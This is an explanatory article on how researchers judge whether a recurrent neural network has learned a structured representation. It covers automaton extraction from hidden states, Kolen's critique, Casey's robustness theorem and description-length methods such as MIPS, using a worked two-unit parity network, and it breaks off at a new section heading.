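# Criteria for calling a recurrent network's learned representation structured

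## What a recurrent network stores, and what "structured" could mean

A recurrent neural network is a computer model that reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or a string of zeros and ones, one item at a time. After each item it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state, which is all it keeps of what it has read. Training adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters) until it produces the right outputs on example sequences. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the hidden state should stand for. Researchers who study a trained network therefore have to ask whether the numbers stand for anything, and whether the numbers have an organisation that a person could write down. Those who answer yes tend to call the representation "structured", a word they use in at least four senses.

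### The update rule and the kinds of network

Two equations cover every network discussed here:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

y(t) = g(h(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state and y(t) is the output. The functions f and g stay the same at every step, and h usually starts as a list of zeros. If two different sequences bring the network to the same hidden state, the same later inputs will produce the same later outputs. Most points in the space of possible hidden states never occur. A reached state is a hidden state that some actual input sequence produces.

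In the plain network, f multiplies the old state and the new item by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the update is h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + w x(t) + b). An older version uses tanh, which maps every number to a value between -1 and 1.

Gated networks add learned gates, which take values between 0 and 1. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), each entry of the new state is a weighted average of the old entry and a newly computed proposal, and a gate sets the weighting. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a memory cell, which is a second vector, in addition to its visible state. One gate scales the old cell, another scales the proposal, and a third controls how much of the cell reaches the visible state.

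The difference between the two gated designs affects what they can store. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out that an LSTM can count by opening both gates fully and adding 1 to a cell at every step. A GRU takes an average, so its entries stay between -1 and 1. They trained ten-unit networks of both kinds to recognise n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, while the GRU was already accepting strings with one b too many once n passed 38. By their analysis, plain recurrent networks can also count with ReLU activations, but not with tanh.

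*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) seems to contradict this, since it proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which cannot count without limit. The conflict comes from different meanings of "finite precision". If each value is stored in a fixed number of bits, the network has only finitely many hidden states, so any counter must eventually run out. Weiss and colleagues instead ask whether the update rule lets the counter keep growing.

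A small network here has from about ten to a few thousand parameters. A plain recurrent network with 16 units that reads one number at a time has 288 parameters in its update rule. A GRU of the same size has three times as many, and an LSTM four times as many. *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained models from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), covers a similar range, from 8 to 1,408 parameters. Even networks this small can be hard to understand. ARC considers that it fully understands a ten-parameter network with two hidden units and more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but it does not yet understand a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

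*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched for the smallest recurrent network that could learn each of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Sixteen of the tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the most demanding needed 81.

### Finite automata and parity

A finite automaton is a much older kind of sequence reader. It has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and a finite alphabet of input symbols. A transition rule gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol, and each state has an output attached. (In the textbook version the output is just "accept" or "reject".)

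The standard toy example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and after each bit the machine's output must indicate whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Two states are enough: Even, which outputs 0, and Odd, which outputs 1. The machine starts in Even, switches states on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0. One state would be too few, because a one-state machine always gives the same output. The two-state machine is therefore the minimal automaton for parity, the one with the fewest states that gives these outputs.

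A recurrent network that reads symbols from a finite alphabet is close to such a machine. Its reached states serve as the machine's states, f as the transition rule and g as the output. If the network reaches only finitely many states, the result is a finite automaton. Building an automaton or a program from a trained network in some such way is called extraction. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extract automata this way, except that they count two hidden states as one when the distance between them falls below a small threshold. For parity, their main task, they trained a plain network of 100 ReLU units on every bit string up to length 10, and it still answered correctly on strings as long as 10,000.

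### A two-unit network for parity

A hundred units are hard to hold in the head. Two are enough for parity, and the following hand-built network will serve as the running example:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + w x(t) + b)

Both rows of W are (1, -2), w = (1, 1), b = (0, -1), and the network starts at (0, 0). The parity is h1 - 2 h2. The network has ten parameters, including the two readout weights.

Both rows of W compute h1 - 2 h2, which recovers the parity so far, and each unit then adds the new bit to get a sum of 0, 1 or 2. The first unit stores this sum. The second subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it holds 1 when the sum is 2 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the second unit from the first turns a sum of 2 into 0, the correct parity after a second 1.

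On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the hidden state goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then (2, 1), then (0, 0), then (1, 0). The readout gives 1, 0, 0, 1, as it should. No input of any length leads anywhere else, because the transitions close up on three reached states:

| Reached state | Parity | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
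| (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

So the network reaches three states for a task that needs two. The rows for (0, 0) and (2, 1) differ only in the name of the state.

### Four criteria

Each sense of "structured" leads to a different question about these ten numbers.

- Compression: the network counts as structured if a smaller automaton, or a short program, gives the same outputs. Can one merge two of the three reached states and still get parity right on every input?
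- Modules: it counts as structured if its units, or subspaces of its hidden state, fall into groups that interact strongly inside each group and weakly across groups. Do the two units do separate jobs, or does each need the other?
- Human-given variables: it counts as structured if one can read off the hidden state a quantity that a researcher named before looking. Does the pair (h1, h2) reveal the last bit, as well as the parity?
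- Causal match with an algorithm: it counts as structured if swapping parts of the hidden state between inputs (an interchange intervention) changes the output in the way a stated algorithm predicts. If one moves the part that carries parity from a run with an odd count into a run with an even count, does the network carry on as though the count had been odd?

A yes to one of these four questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. Much of the disagreement comes from two confusions that can easily arise with any of them.

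### What the network computes and how it does so

Another two-unit network for parity has a W with rows (1, 1) and (-1, -1), w = (-1, 1) and b = (0, 0). It again starts at (0, 0), and h1 + h2 gives the parity. This network gives the same output as the first on every bit string. It also reaches three states, but they are (0, 0) for an even count and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for an odd count. Its hidden state therefore shows whether the last bit was a 0 or a 1 only when the count is odd, while the first network's does so only when the count is even.

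The two-state minimal automaton is a property of the input-output function. Any network that gets parity right on every string has that same minimal automaton, whatever its weights, so finding it confirms what the network computes but gives little information about how. The number of reached states and the trace of the last bit depend on how the network realises the function. The 100-unit network of van Rossem and Saxe ended training with far more than two states, although its automaton reduced to the parity machine once they had merged the redundant ones.

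Two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden representations, in the cases where people can do the algebra. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two linear layers, where the hidden layer is W1 x and the output is W2 W1 x. Replacing W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the hidden layer without changing the output. This leaves so much freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe could pick weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items perfectly while the items' hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant.

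These networks are not recurrent, but Michaud and colleagues use the same kind of freedom in recurrent networks with a linear update, where a change of coordinates does not alter the behaviour. With ReLU, fewer changes of coordinates preserve the behaviour. One can still reorder the units, or multiply a unit by a positive number and compensate elsewhere, but a general rotation would change which values ReLU sets to zero.

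Networks that solve the same task can differ by more than a change of coordinates, which leaves the underlying dynamics the same. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) gives an example where the dynamics themselves differ. A linear recurrent network receives a brief pulse and must output the pulse's size after a fixed delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the value in a single direction of the hidden state for the whole delay. A solution close to the best for minimizing activity is a long chain that passes the value from one direction to the next, amplifying it along the way, so that it reaches the output on time. Both solutions meet the task's requirement, which concerns only the output at the moment of readout.

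In the low-activity networks, the directions in which activity varies most are not the ones that most influence the output. A researcher looking for structure who kept only the high-variance directions would miss much of the mechanism.

Ordinary training can reach different solutions, so the issue is a practical one. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with identical settings on the same task and got qualitatively different solutions, which they sorted into a handful of classes. Braun and colleagues show that this freedom has limits. In their linear networks, robustness to input noise leaves the hidden layer nearly free, whereas robustness to weight noise forces it to reflect the task. So a network's outputs, even on new inputs, are poor evidence about its hidden states, and a pressure on the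 weights may be better evidence.

### What is in the network and what the analyst brings

In the first parity network, h1 holds the previous parity plus the latest bit. On every bit string of length one or two, this sum equals the number of ones, so someone who tested only those strings and looked only at h1 would naturally report that the unit counts ones. But h1 is 1 on the input 1, 1, 1 and 0 on 1, 1, 0, where the counts are 3 and 2. The counting interpretation came from the analyst's reading of too few inputs.

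Computer scientist John Kolen raised a general version of this worry in the early 1990s, when researchers had begun extracting automata from trained networks by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state. By the usual definition, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, but hidden states grouped by closeness may not meet this condition. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen ran a three-unit tanh network from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. An automaton extracted from such regions appears to move at random even though the network is deterministic, and using finer regions only delays this apparent randomness.

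Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, extended the point using a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is to the left or right of a line, and gets runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length. Describing the records from wheels of many speeds requires a context-free grammar, the kind that can match brackets and that no finite automaton can replace. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, describing the records requires a more powerful context-sensitive grammar, even though the wheels haven't changed. Kolen concluded that the "researcher's bias" makes a dynamical system equivalent to an automaton.

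That goes too far for networks like the running example. Its three reached states are exact points with exact transitions between them, and nobody had to draw regions to find them. Analysts who start with a particular automaton in mind also don't always find it in the network. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise regular languages, those that finite automata can recognise, and looked for a simple function from hidden states to the states of the minimal automaton. The function they found mapped only to the states of a coarser automaton, which merges small groups of the minimal automaton's states.

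But Kolen's complaint still partly applies even when the states are exact, because the analyst still chooses what to call them. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) do not lie on a line, so for any three numbers assigned to them, some weighted sum of h1 and h2 plus a constant produces exactly those numbers. A perfect linear readout of a variable from this network therefore shows that the variable depends only on the reached state, but not that the network uses the variable.

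## Compression into a smaller finite automaton

The two-unit parity network reaches only three hidden states, and each additional bit keeps it within those three. Checking the six transitions between them is therefore enough to determine whether the network gets every bit string right. Testing sample strings could never establish this, because there is always a longer string.

The best argument for treating compression as a mark of structure is that it lets correct behavior on short strings extend to long ones. A network can fit its training data by giving every history its own hidden state, but that fit doesn't determine how it handles longer histories. If infinitely many histories instead share a few states, each step on a long string repeats a step that already occurs on a short one. A network that gets those steps right works at any length, and it has learned an algorithm in a fairly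 strict sense.

### When two histories may share a state

Two histories u and v may share a state if, for every continuation w, the sequences uw and vw produce the same output. The continuation may be empty, so u and v must themselves produce the same output. For parity, the histories 11 and 0 may share a state because both have even parity and any further bits change both parities in the same way, but 1 and 0 may not because their parities already differ.

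Two histories belong to the same group if every continuation leads to the same result after both, and the minimal automaton has exactly one state per group (the Myhill–Nerode theorem). Some tasks need infinitely many groups. In the language of n a's followed by n b's, for example, the continuation bb completes aa but not aaa. A similar continuation separates any other two numbers of a's, so no finite automaton recognises the language.

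With a finite table of transitions, checking every continuation is quick. The first step is to group the states by output. In the running example, (0, 0) and (2, 1) both output 0, so they go in one group, and (1, 0) goes in another. The next step is to look for a symbol that sends two members of a group to different groups, and to split the group if there is one. Here a 0 sends both members of the first group to (0, 0) and a 1 sends both to (1, 0), so the two states merge, leaving the two-state parity machine. Hopcroft's algorithm, from 1971, does this efficiently for large automata.

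Correct outputs on short strings are not enough by themselves, because a machine can still fail on longer ones. For example, a machine that counts ones up to two and then stays where it is, with outputs 0, 1 and 0 for its three states, agrees with parity on every string of up to two bits but fails on 1, 1, 1. In general, two automata with m and n states agree everywhere if they agree on all strings up to length m + n - 2, which is 3 in this case. Using this rule requires knowing how many states the network reaches. Nobody can determine that by inspecting the weights of a network with a hundred real-valued units, so researchers extract an automaton from the network instead.

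### Clustering hidden states

The oldest extraction method assumes that nearby hidden states belong to the same state of an automaton. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, trace it to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used a simple version as a baseline in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. It runs the network on sample strings and records, after every symbol, the hidden state and whether the network accepts the string so far. K-means then groups these hidden states into a preset number of clusters (20 in their baseline), and each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. The starting state is the cluster that contains the network's initial state. A majority vote among a cluster's members determines whether it accepts, and a separate vote for each symbol determines the next cluster.

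If an input of 1 sends half of a cluster's members to one cluster and half to another, those members probably should not share a state, but the vote discards this evidence and keeps them together.

Merrill and Tsilivis tried the baseline on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two letters that serve as the usual benchmark. One contains all strings without aaa, and another contains all strings with an even number of each letter. Clustering found the right automaton for six of the seven. For the other, it produced a one-state automaton that matched the network only 57% of the time. Strings in that language have a block of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any block may be empty.

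Omlin and Giles (1996) proposed another way to divide the space, which is to cut each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this with two intervals per dimension, which gives 2^50 cells for even their smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds they had no complete automaton. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. Their accuracy on the strings they did cover was often above 99%, but Weiss and colleagues point out that each hidden state may have had its own cell, in which case there was no compression.

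### Learning from queries

Weiss and colleagues instead adapted L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

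L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fills it in with membership queries. Histories with identical rows share a state, so L* compares histories on a finite list of continuations instead of all possible ones. Once the table defines a complete automaton, L* submits it as an equivalence query, and any counterexample supplies a new continuation. For parity, the empty continuation is enough to separate the history 1 from the empty history, and the first automaton L* proposes is the correct two-state machine.

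Membership queries are easy, because one just runs the network on the string. Equivalence queries are the hard part, since for recurrent networks in general the question is undecidable. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately, using a second automaton that they build from a partition of the hidden-state space. The partition starts as a single region. They step through the two automata in parallel until they find a conflict, and then run the network on the strings concerned. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. If the partition was too coarse, they train a classifier to split the region in two, and start the comparison again. (The first split is more aggressive and cuts along up to ten dimensions at once.)

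This method is only partly black-box. The automaton it returns depends only on which strings the network accepts, but the search for counterexamples uses hidden states. A fully black-box version would compare the network and the automaton on random strings. Weiss and colleagues tried both versions on two networks they had trained to recognise balanced parentheses. Within 400 seconds, random sampling produced automata that handled parentheses nested two or three deep, while the search through hidden states reached a depth of eight.

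The search also exposed networks that had not learned their task despite perfect scores. One LSTM, trained on simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction from this network never finished. L* got stuck at an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network does. The failure is informative because the method recovered the target language exactly in 36 of 54 trials with randomly generated regular languages.

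The procedure can appear to succeed when the two automata agree with each other but are both wrong about the network. In one of the 54 trials, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. L* also builds its automaton only from the network's accept or reject outputs, so it can return the same automaton for two networks whose hidden states have nothing in common.

### Merging the states of a tree

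State merging starts from a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of the strings in a sample. Merrill and Tsilivis use 300 strings of length 10 in their main comparison. They label each state with the network's output and hidden state after reading that prefix. The tree has no loops, so it cannot process strings outside the sample.

The method then merges two tree states if both accept or both reject, and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds 1 - κ, where κ is usually 0.01. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton read strings of any length. Hopcroft's algorithm then removes any remaining duplicate states.

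This method found the right automaton for six of the Tomita languages on every run. For the language on which clustering failed, it succeeded on three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy. The results depend heavily on the merging threshold κ. On the language of repetitions of ab, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold left a correct automaton with many duplicate states. Merging too little is therefore safer, because minimisation can remove the duplicates.

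Like clustering, state merging looks inside the network, and it does not check the sharing condition directly. It compares only current verdicts and lets closeness stand in for agreement on every continuation. Merrill and Tsilivis justify this for saturated networks, in which every tanh unit is at -1 or 1. A fully saturated network has only finitely many possible hidden states, so it is already an automaton. For a nearly saturated one, they prove that two hidden states that pass the cosine check correspond to the same saturated state if

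√κ < √2 (1/√d - ε)

where d is the number of units and ε is the largest distance between a hidden state and its saturated version, with all vectors scaled to length 1. For 100 units and κ = 0.01, ε has to be below about 0.03. They did not use this bound to set κ, because a small value followed by minimisation worked well enough.

Merrill and Tsilivis also kept training their networks for about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), although the networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within the first one or two. Over that time, the number of states left after merging tended to fall for six of the seven languages, with some sharp spikes. For the language in which the numbers of a's and b's must leave the same remainder when divided by 3, the network yielded a correct automaton from far fewer sample strings after 20 epochs than after 2.

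The extracted automata became better, whereas they should have become worse if the hidden states had drifted together and the threshold was now merging states that should stay apart. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that the weights keep growing during training and push the units towards saturation. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) had already observed that networks can become true finite automata if training lasts long enough. They attributed this to attractors, sets of hidden states that nearby states move towards.

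More recent work extends extraction to other inputs and machines. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts state merging to real-number inputs, for which a tree with a branch for every possible input would be infeasible. The analyst divides the inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers, and each transition carries an interval instead of a letter. On numerical versions of the Tomita languages, the extracted automata had between one and four states and matched the networks on all the test strings. But the intervals widen as states merge, so an automaton may accept strings that the network rejects. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) covers tree automata, which read branching structures instead of strings.

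### How training merges states

Van Rossem and Saxe studied how this compression develops in their 100-unit parity network. They trained the network from small random weights, using plain gradient descent without regularisation, and extracted an automaton after every epoch. They treated two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than 0.01 of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

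At first the automaton has few states and its outputs are arbitrary. It then grows into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. When the training error reaches zero, states begin to merge, and they keep merging until they form a closed, finite set. The error on longer strings then drops for all lengths at once.

Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, and in every pair the two histories agreed on all future outputs. This agreement was almost inevitable because the task was parity. Two histories with the same hidden state get the same output, so a network that fits its training data cannot have merged an even history with an odd one. Two histories with the same parity also agree on all future outputs. The count therefore shows that the mergers did no harm, but it does not explain why they happened.

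The proposed explanation relies on continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states give nearby outputs. Suppose two histories have nearby hidden states and require the same outputs, and the network already produces the correct outputs for one of them. Moving the other history's hidden state towards that one also moves its output towards the correct value, so gradient descent can reduce the error by pulling the two states together.

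To make this precise, they model a single pair of hidden states, h1 and h2, as vectors that training can move freely. Each of the N continuations in the training data gets its own smooth output function. For nearby states, the squared distance at the end of training is

||h2 - h1||² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

with

A = D - r P/D

B² = r T

Here D is the initial squared distance between the hidden states, P is the average squared difference between the outputs the network initially gives for the two histories, and T is the same average for the correct outputs. The factor r is N times the ratio of the hidden states' learning speed to that of the output functions.

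If the two histories ever call for different outputs, B is positive and so is the final distance. If they never do, B is zero, and the final distance is zero when A is negative. A pair therefore merges when B = 0 and A < 0. In terms of the training set-up, this roughly means that the correct outputs agree on every continuation and that

C < N G^(n - m)

C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor, below 1, by which one update shrinks distances at the start of training. The shorter history has length m, and the shortest continuation has length n, which is 0 here.

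Because G is below 1, the right-hand side can become very large for long histories. If G were 0.1 and training strings had up to 10 bits, the right-hand side would be about 51,000 for a two-bit history, which has 511 continuations, and 700 million for an eight-bit history, which has only 7. Long histories should therefore merge more readily than short ones, and in the experiment mergers occurred only above a certain length.

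The condition also predicts that mergers need enough data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary. All the networks fitted their training data, but those on one side of the boundary kept the complete tree and scored 0.5 on strings of 100 bits, the same as guessing, while those on the other side formed a finite automaton and scored 1.0. This is the best evidence for the criterion, because the number of states distinguishes networks that training error does not.

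The basic model does not account for the tree phase, because the hidden states of two histories that agree can only move closer together in it. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore let the two states drift at different speeds, as they would if the histories had different lengths. The states can then move apart before they merge. In the trained network, this was more common for pairs of histories that differed more in length. The average distance between hidden states grew throughout training, so a general shrinking of the space cannot explain the mergers.

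The merger condition also helps explain the redundant states in the final automaton. Short histories often failed to meet it, and some longer ones may never have come close enough to merge. The redundant states don't reduce accuracy, because the automaton only needs every transition to lead to one of its existing states. Results were similar for tanh networks and for tasks from random automata with up to seven states.

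Training on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton does not guarantee that a finite learned automaton is correct, although Van Rossem and Saxe write that it does. For parity that length is 2, and the machine that counts to two and then stays put is a counterexample. The required length must also depend on the size of the learned automaton. This does not affect the result for their own network, because they reduced its automaton and found the parity machine.

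### Kolen's objection

The methods that examine a network's hidden states all use closeness between those states in some way, and Kolen objected to this in *Fool's Gold*. In his three-unit network, nearby starting points soon lead to different outputs, so even a threshold of 0.01 would have merged states whose later outputs differ.

Kolen rejected the idea that such a network calls for a more powerful kind of machine than a finite automaton, because the way an observer divides a continuous space can itself make the record look more complex, as with the dot on the spinning wheel. Kolen and Pollack argued more generally that neither the number of states nor the class of grammar is an objective property of a physical system. A rock never changes state at one level of description, but at the atomic level it passes through a huge number of states. They cite Hilary Putnam's argument that any open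 physical system can be interpreted as an arbitrary finite automaton, and John Searle's claim that his wall must be running the word processor WordStar, if only one could pick out the right bits.

But the rock and the wheel have no input. The observer records what happened and labels it afterwards. An automaton extracted from a network must give the right next state for every symbol, even on strings not used to build it, and labels chosen afterwards cannot ensure that. Kolen's three-unit network also has no input, and it performs no task. These examples show that an observer's partition can create an automaton, but not that it does so whenever extraction succeeds. With L*, a poor partition can slow the search or end it too early, but it cannot add states, because L* adds a state only when it finds strings that the network treats differently.

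Kolen made an exception for engineers who only want the automaton and will throw the network away. Ginn and colleagues, who are in this position, build transducers, automata that write symbols as they read, for tasks such as adding the right endings to words. They cluster hidden states with k-means, then split a cluster when enough of its states differ in their next step. For Cebuano, the resulting transducer was as accurate as one that linguistics students had built by hand (86.5%). For Tagalog, the extracted transducer was only 38.3% accurate, compared with 77.8% for the hand-built one.

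Ginn and colleagues also change the training to make extraction easier. They penalise weight matrices that can stretch distances a lot, which discourages the kind of spreading Kolen found. The penalty cannot be pushed to its limit on every task. Parity, for example, depends on the first bit however long the string is, and the effect of that bit would fade if every update shrank all distances by a fixed factor. Their results are also weak evidence about networks trained without extraction in mind.

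### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gives a more general answer to Kolen. He considered networks that run a finite automaton robustly, meaning that they still give the right outputs when a little noise disturbs the hidden state. He proved that such a network must organise its hidden states in a way that mirrors the automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on discrete-time recurrent neural networks (DTRNNs), explains that the space of hidden states must contain a separate closed region for each state of the automaton. Each region must have a nonempty interior, so that it contains at least a small ball.

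The region for a state q can consist of all hidden states from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton started in q. This applies the sharing condition to points in space, so the network's future outputs determine the regions, rather than an observer's choice. If a symbol takes the automaton from q to r, the network's update on that symbol must also send every point in the region for q into the region for r.

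The regions must have some size for the network to tolerate noise. If the network tolerates any disturbance smaller than some amount, all points within that distance of a reached state must lead to the same future outputs as that state. Kolen's network cannot meet this requirement, because tiny differences in its hidden state soon change its output.

The theorem covers only robust networks, however, and the two-unit parity network is not robust. Suppose it reads only zeros and a disturbance adds 0.01 to its first unit after every step. The readout should stay at 0, but the update does not correct the error, so the readout rises by 0.01 each step and reaches 0.5, halfway between the two parities, after fifty steps. A smaller disturbance would take longer to have the same effect. Without noise, the network is still exactly an automaton. For a trained network whose hidden states only come close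 to one another, the natural test is to disturb them and check whether the outputs on long strings stay the same. The accuracy of van Rossem and Saxe's network on strings of 10,000 bits suggests that small differences do not build up, but it is weaker evidence than a test with added noise.

The theorem also does not limit redundancy. Two distant clumps of hidden states with the same future belong to the same region, so a robust network can still have many more clumps than its minimal automaton has states.

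Casey also concluded that recurrent networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. His original proof was faulty, and *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) gave a correct one. A noisy network therefore cannot count without limit. An LSTM that recognises n a's followed by n b's by adding 1 to a memory cell needs more states as n grows, so it does badly on this criterion even though a few lines of code could describe what it does.

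## Compression into a program or a short explanation

An automaton needs a separate state for every value it has to remember, so it grows quickly on tasks that involve numbers. The minimal automaton needs 202 states to recognise n a's followed by n b's for n up to 100, and 2,002 for n up to 1,000. An automaton that outputs the sum of the last five digits it has read needs 100,000 states. A program can do the counting with one variable and the summing with five.

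A wider criterion calls a network structured if some description much shorter than its weights reproduces what it does. The description can be a program in any language rather than a short list of states, so this criterion better accommodates an LSTM that has learned to count. Applying it requires a way to measure length and a rule for handling descriptions that are nearly right.

### Program bits and error bits

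Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, deals with mistakes by charging for them. The score to minimise is

|G| + |D : G|

where |G| is the number of bits it takes to write down the program G, and |D : G| is the number of extra bits it takes to recover the data D once one has G.

Suppose a network reads every bit string of length 1 to 10, which makes 2,046 strings, and outputs the parity of all but ten of them. Eleven bits are enough to point to any one string, so a list of ten exceptions takes 110 bits. If a parity program takes 40 bits, the options might look like this:

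| Description | Program bits | Error bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all the outputs | 0 | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| Parity program | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Parity program plus a rule that covers eight of the exceptions | 90 | 22 | 112 |

The extra rule takes 50 bits to state and saves 88, so including it shortens the description. A rule of the same length that covered only three exceptions would lengthen the description, because it would save only 33 bits.

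The update rule of a 16-unit plain network has 288 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up 9,216 bits, which is more than the list of outputs takes up here. So on a finite set of inputs, a description shorter than the weights may mean very little. To be convincing, it should also be much shorter than the list of outputs.

When a program predicts probabilities, the error bits are the sum of log2(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to each symbol that came next. A symbol given probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one given 0.9 adds about 0.15 bits.

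### How the language changes the count

The number of bits needed to write a program depends on the language. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) describe a network by its units and connections. They write each weight as a signed fraction, so a weight of 1 takes 5 bits and a weight of 2/5 takes 12. They chose the bit lengths of the activation functions by hand, assigning 0 bits to a linear unit, 2 to squaring, 4 to ReLU and 8 to a step function.

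With these code lengths, the two-unit ReLU network for parity takes 59 bits, excluding the bits that record the wiring. A network with a single squaring unit takes only 12 bits. It computes parity because (h - x)² is 1 when the bits h and x differ and 0 when they agree. If squaring took 60 bits to encode instead of 2, the ReLU network would be shorter, even though the parity task would be the same.

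By a standard theorem, the length of the shortest program for an object can differ between two general-purpose languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant matters little for large objects, but for a network with ten weights, the translator may be longer than the rest of the description.

### From hidden states to Python

Michaud and colleagues look for the program inside the network using MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). For each task, they start from the smallest network they found that was perfect on 65,536 test samples. In these networks, the update f and readout g are both small feed-forward networks.

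MIPS then simplifies the weights. If the update is linear, MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that the dimensions interact as little as possible, and it rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For example, when the task was to sum the last five numbers, the program Michaud and colleagues got without simplification had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and update rules such as b - c - d - e + x + 480. With simplification, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program adds them up.

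The next step is to find a code in the hidden states. MIPS collects the hidden states from the training examples and checks for two patterns:

- Bits: the states form 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two of tight clusters, and each cluster stands for a string of bits. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.
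- Integers: the states lie on a stretched and slanted grid, possibly with gaps, and each grid point stands for a list of integers. In one dimension, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

With such a code, f and g become lookup tables whose inputs and outputs are bits or integers. MIPS then uses symbolic regression to find the simplest formula that fits each table. It tries Boolean formulas for bits, and for integers it tries a linear formula, then a brute-force search over combinations of simple operations. Finally, it puts the formulas into a Python loop.

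Binary addition shows the whole process. The network reads two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the smallest digits. Its hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS codes as an output bit a and a carry bit b. For new digits c and d, the program it produces is

next a = b XOR c XOR d

next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is how people add on paper. Michaud and colleagues also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing the network could not have shown.

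MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 benchmark tasks, including parity. It solved 17 of the 18 tasks that called for linear regression, 10 of the 15 that called for Boolean formulas, and only 5 of the 27 that needed the brute-force search. It failed on the remaining two tasks, which Michaud and colleagues had not expected it to solve.

MIPS failed for two main reasons. In some networks the hidden states were close to a grid, but noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS isn't written to handle. A program that MIPS finds proves that the network has a short description, but neither kind of failure is evidence that it lacks one, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for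 an arbitrary object.

The 32 successes also come from a favourable sample. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, and they looked for the smallest network for each task, which makes an untidy solution less likely. Their comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30 of the tasks in early 2024, is now only of historical interest. It also compared only ways to write programs, because GPT-4 was given examples of the task and not the network.

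### Networks trained to be short

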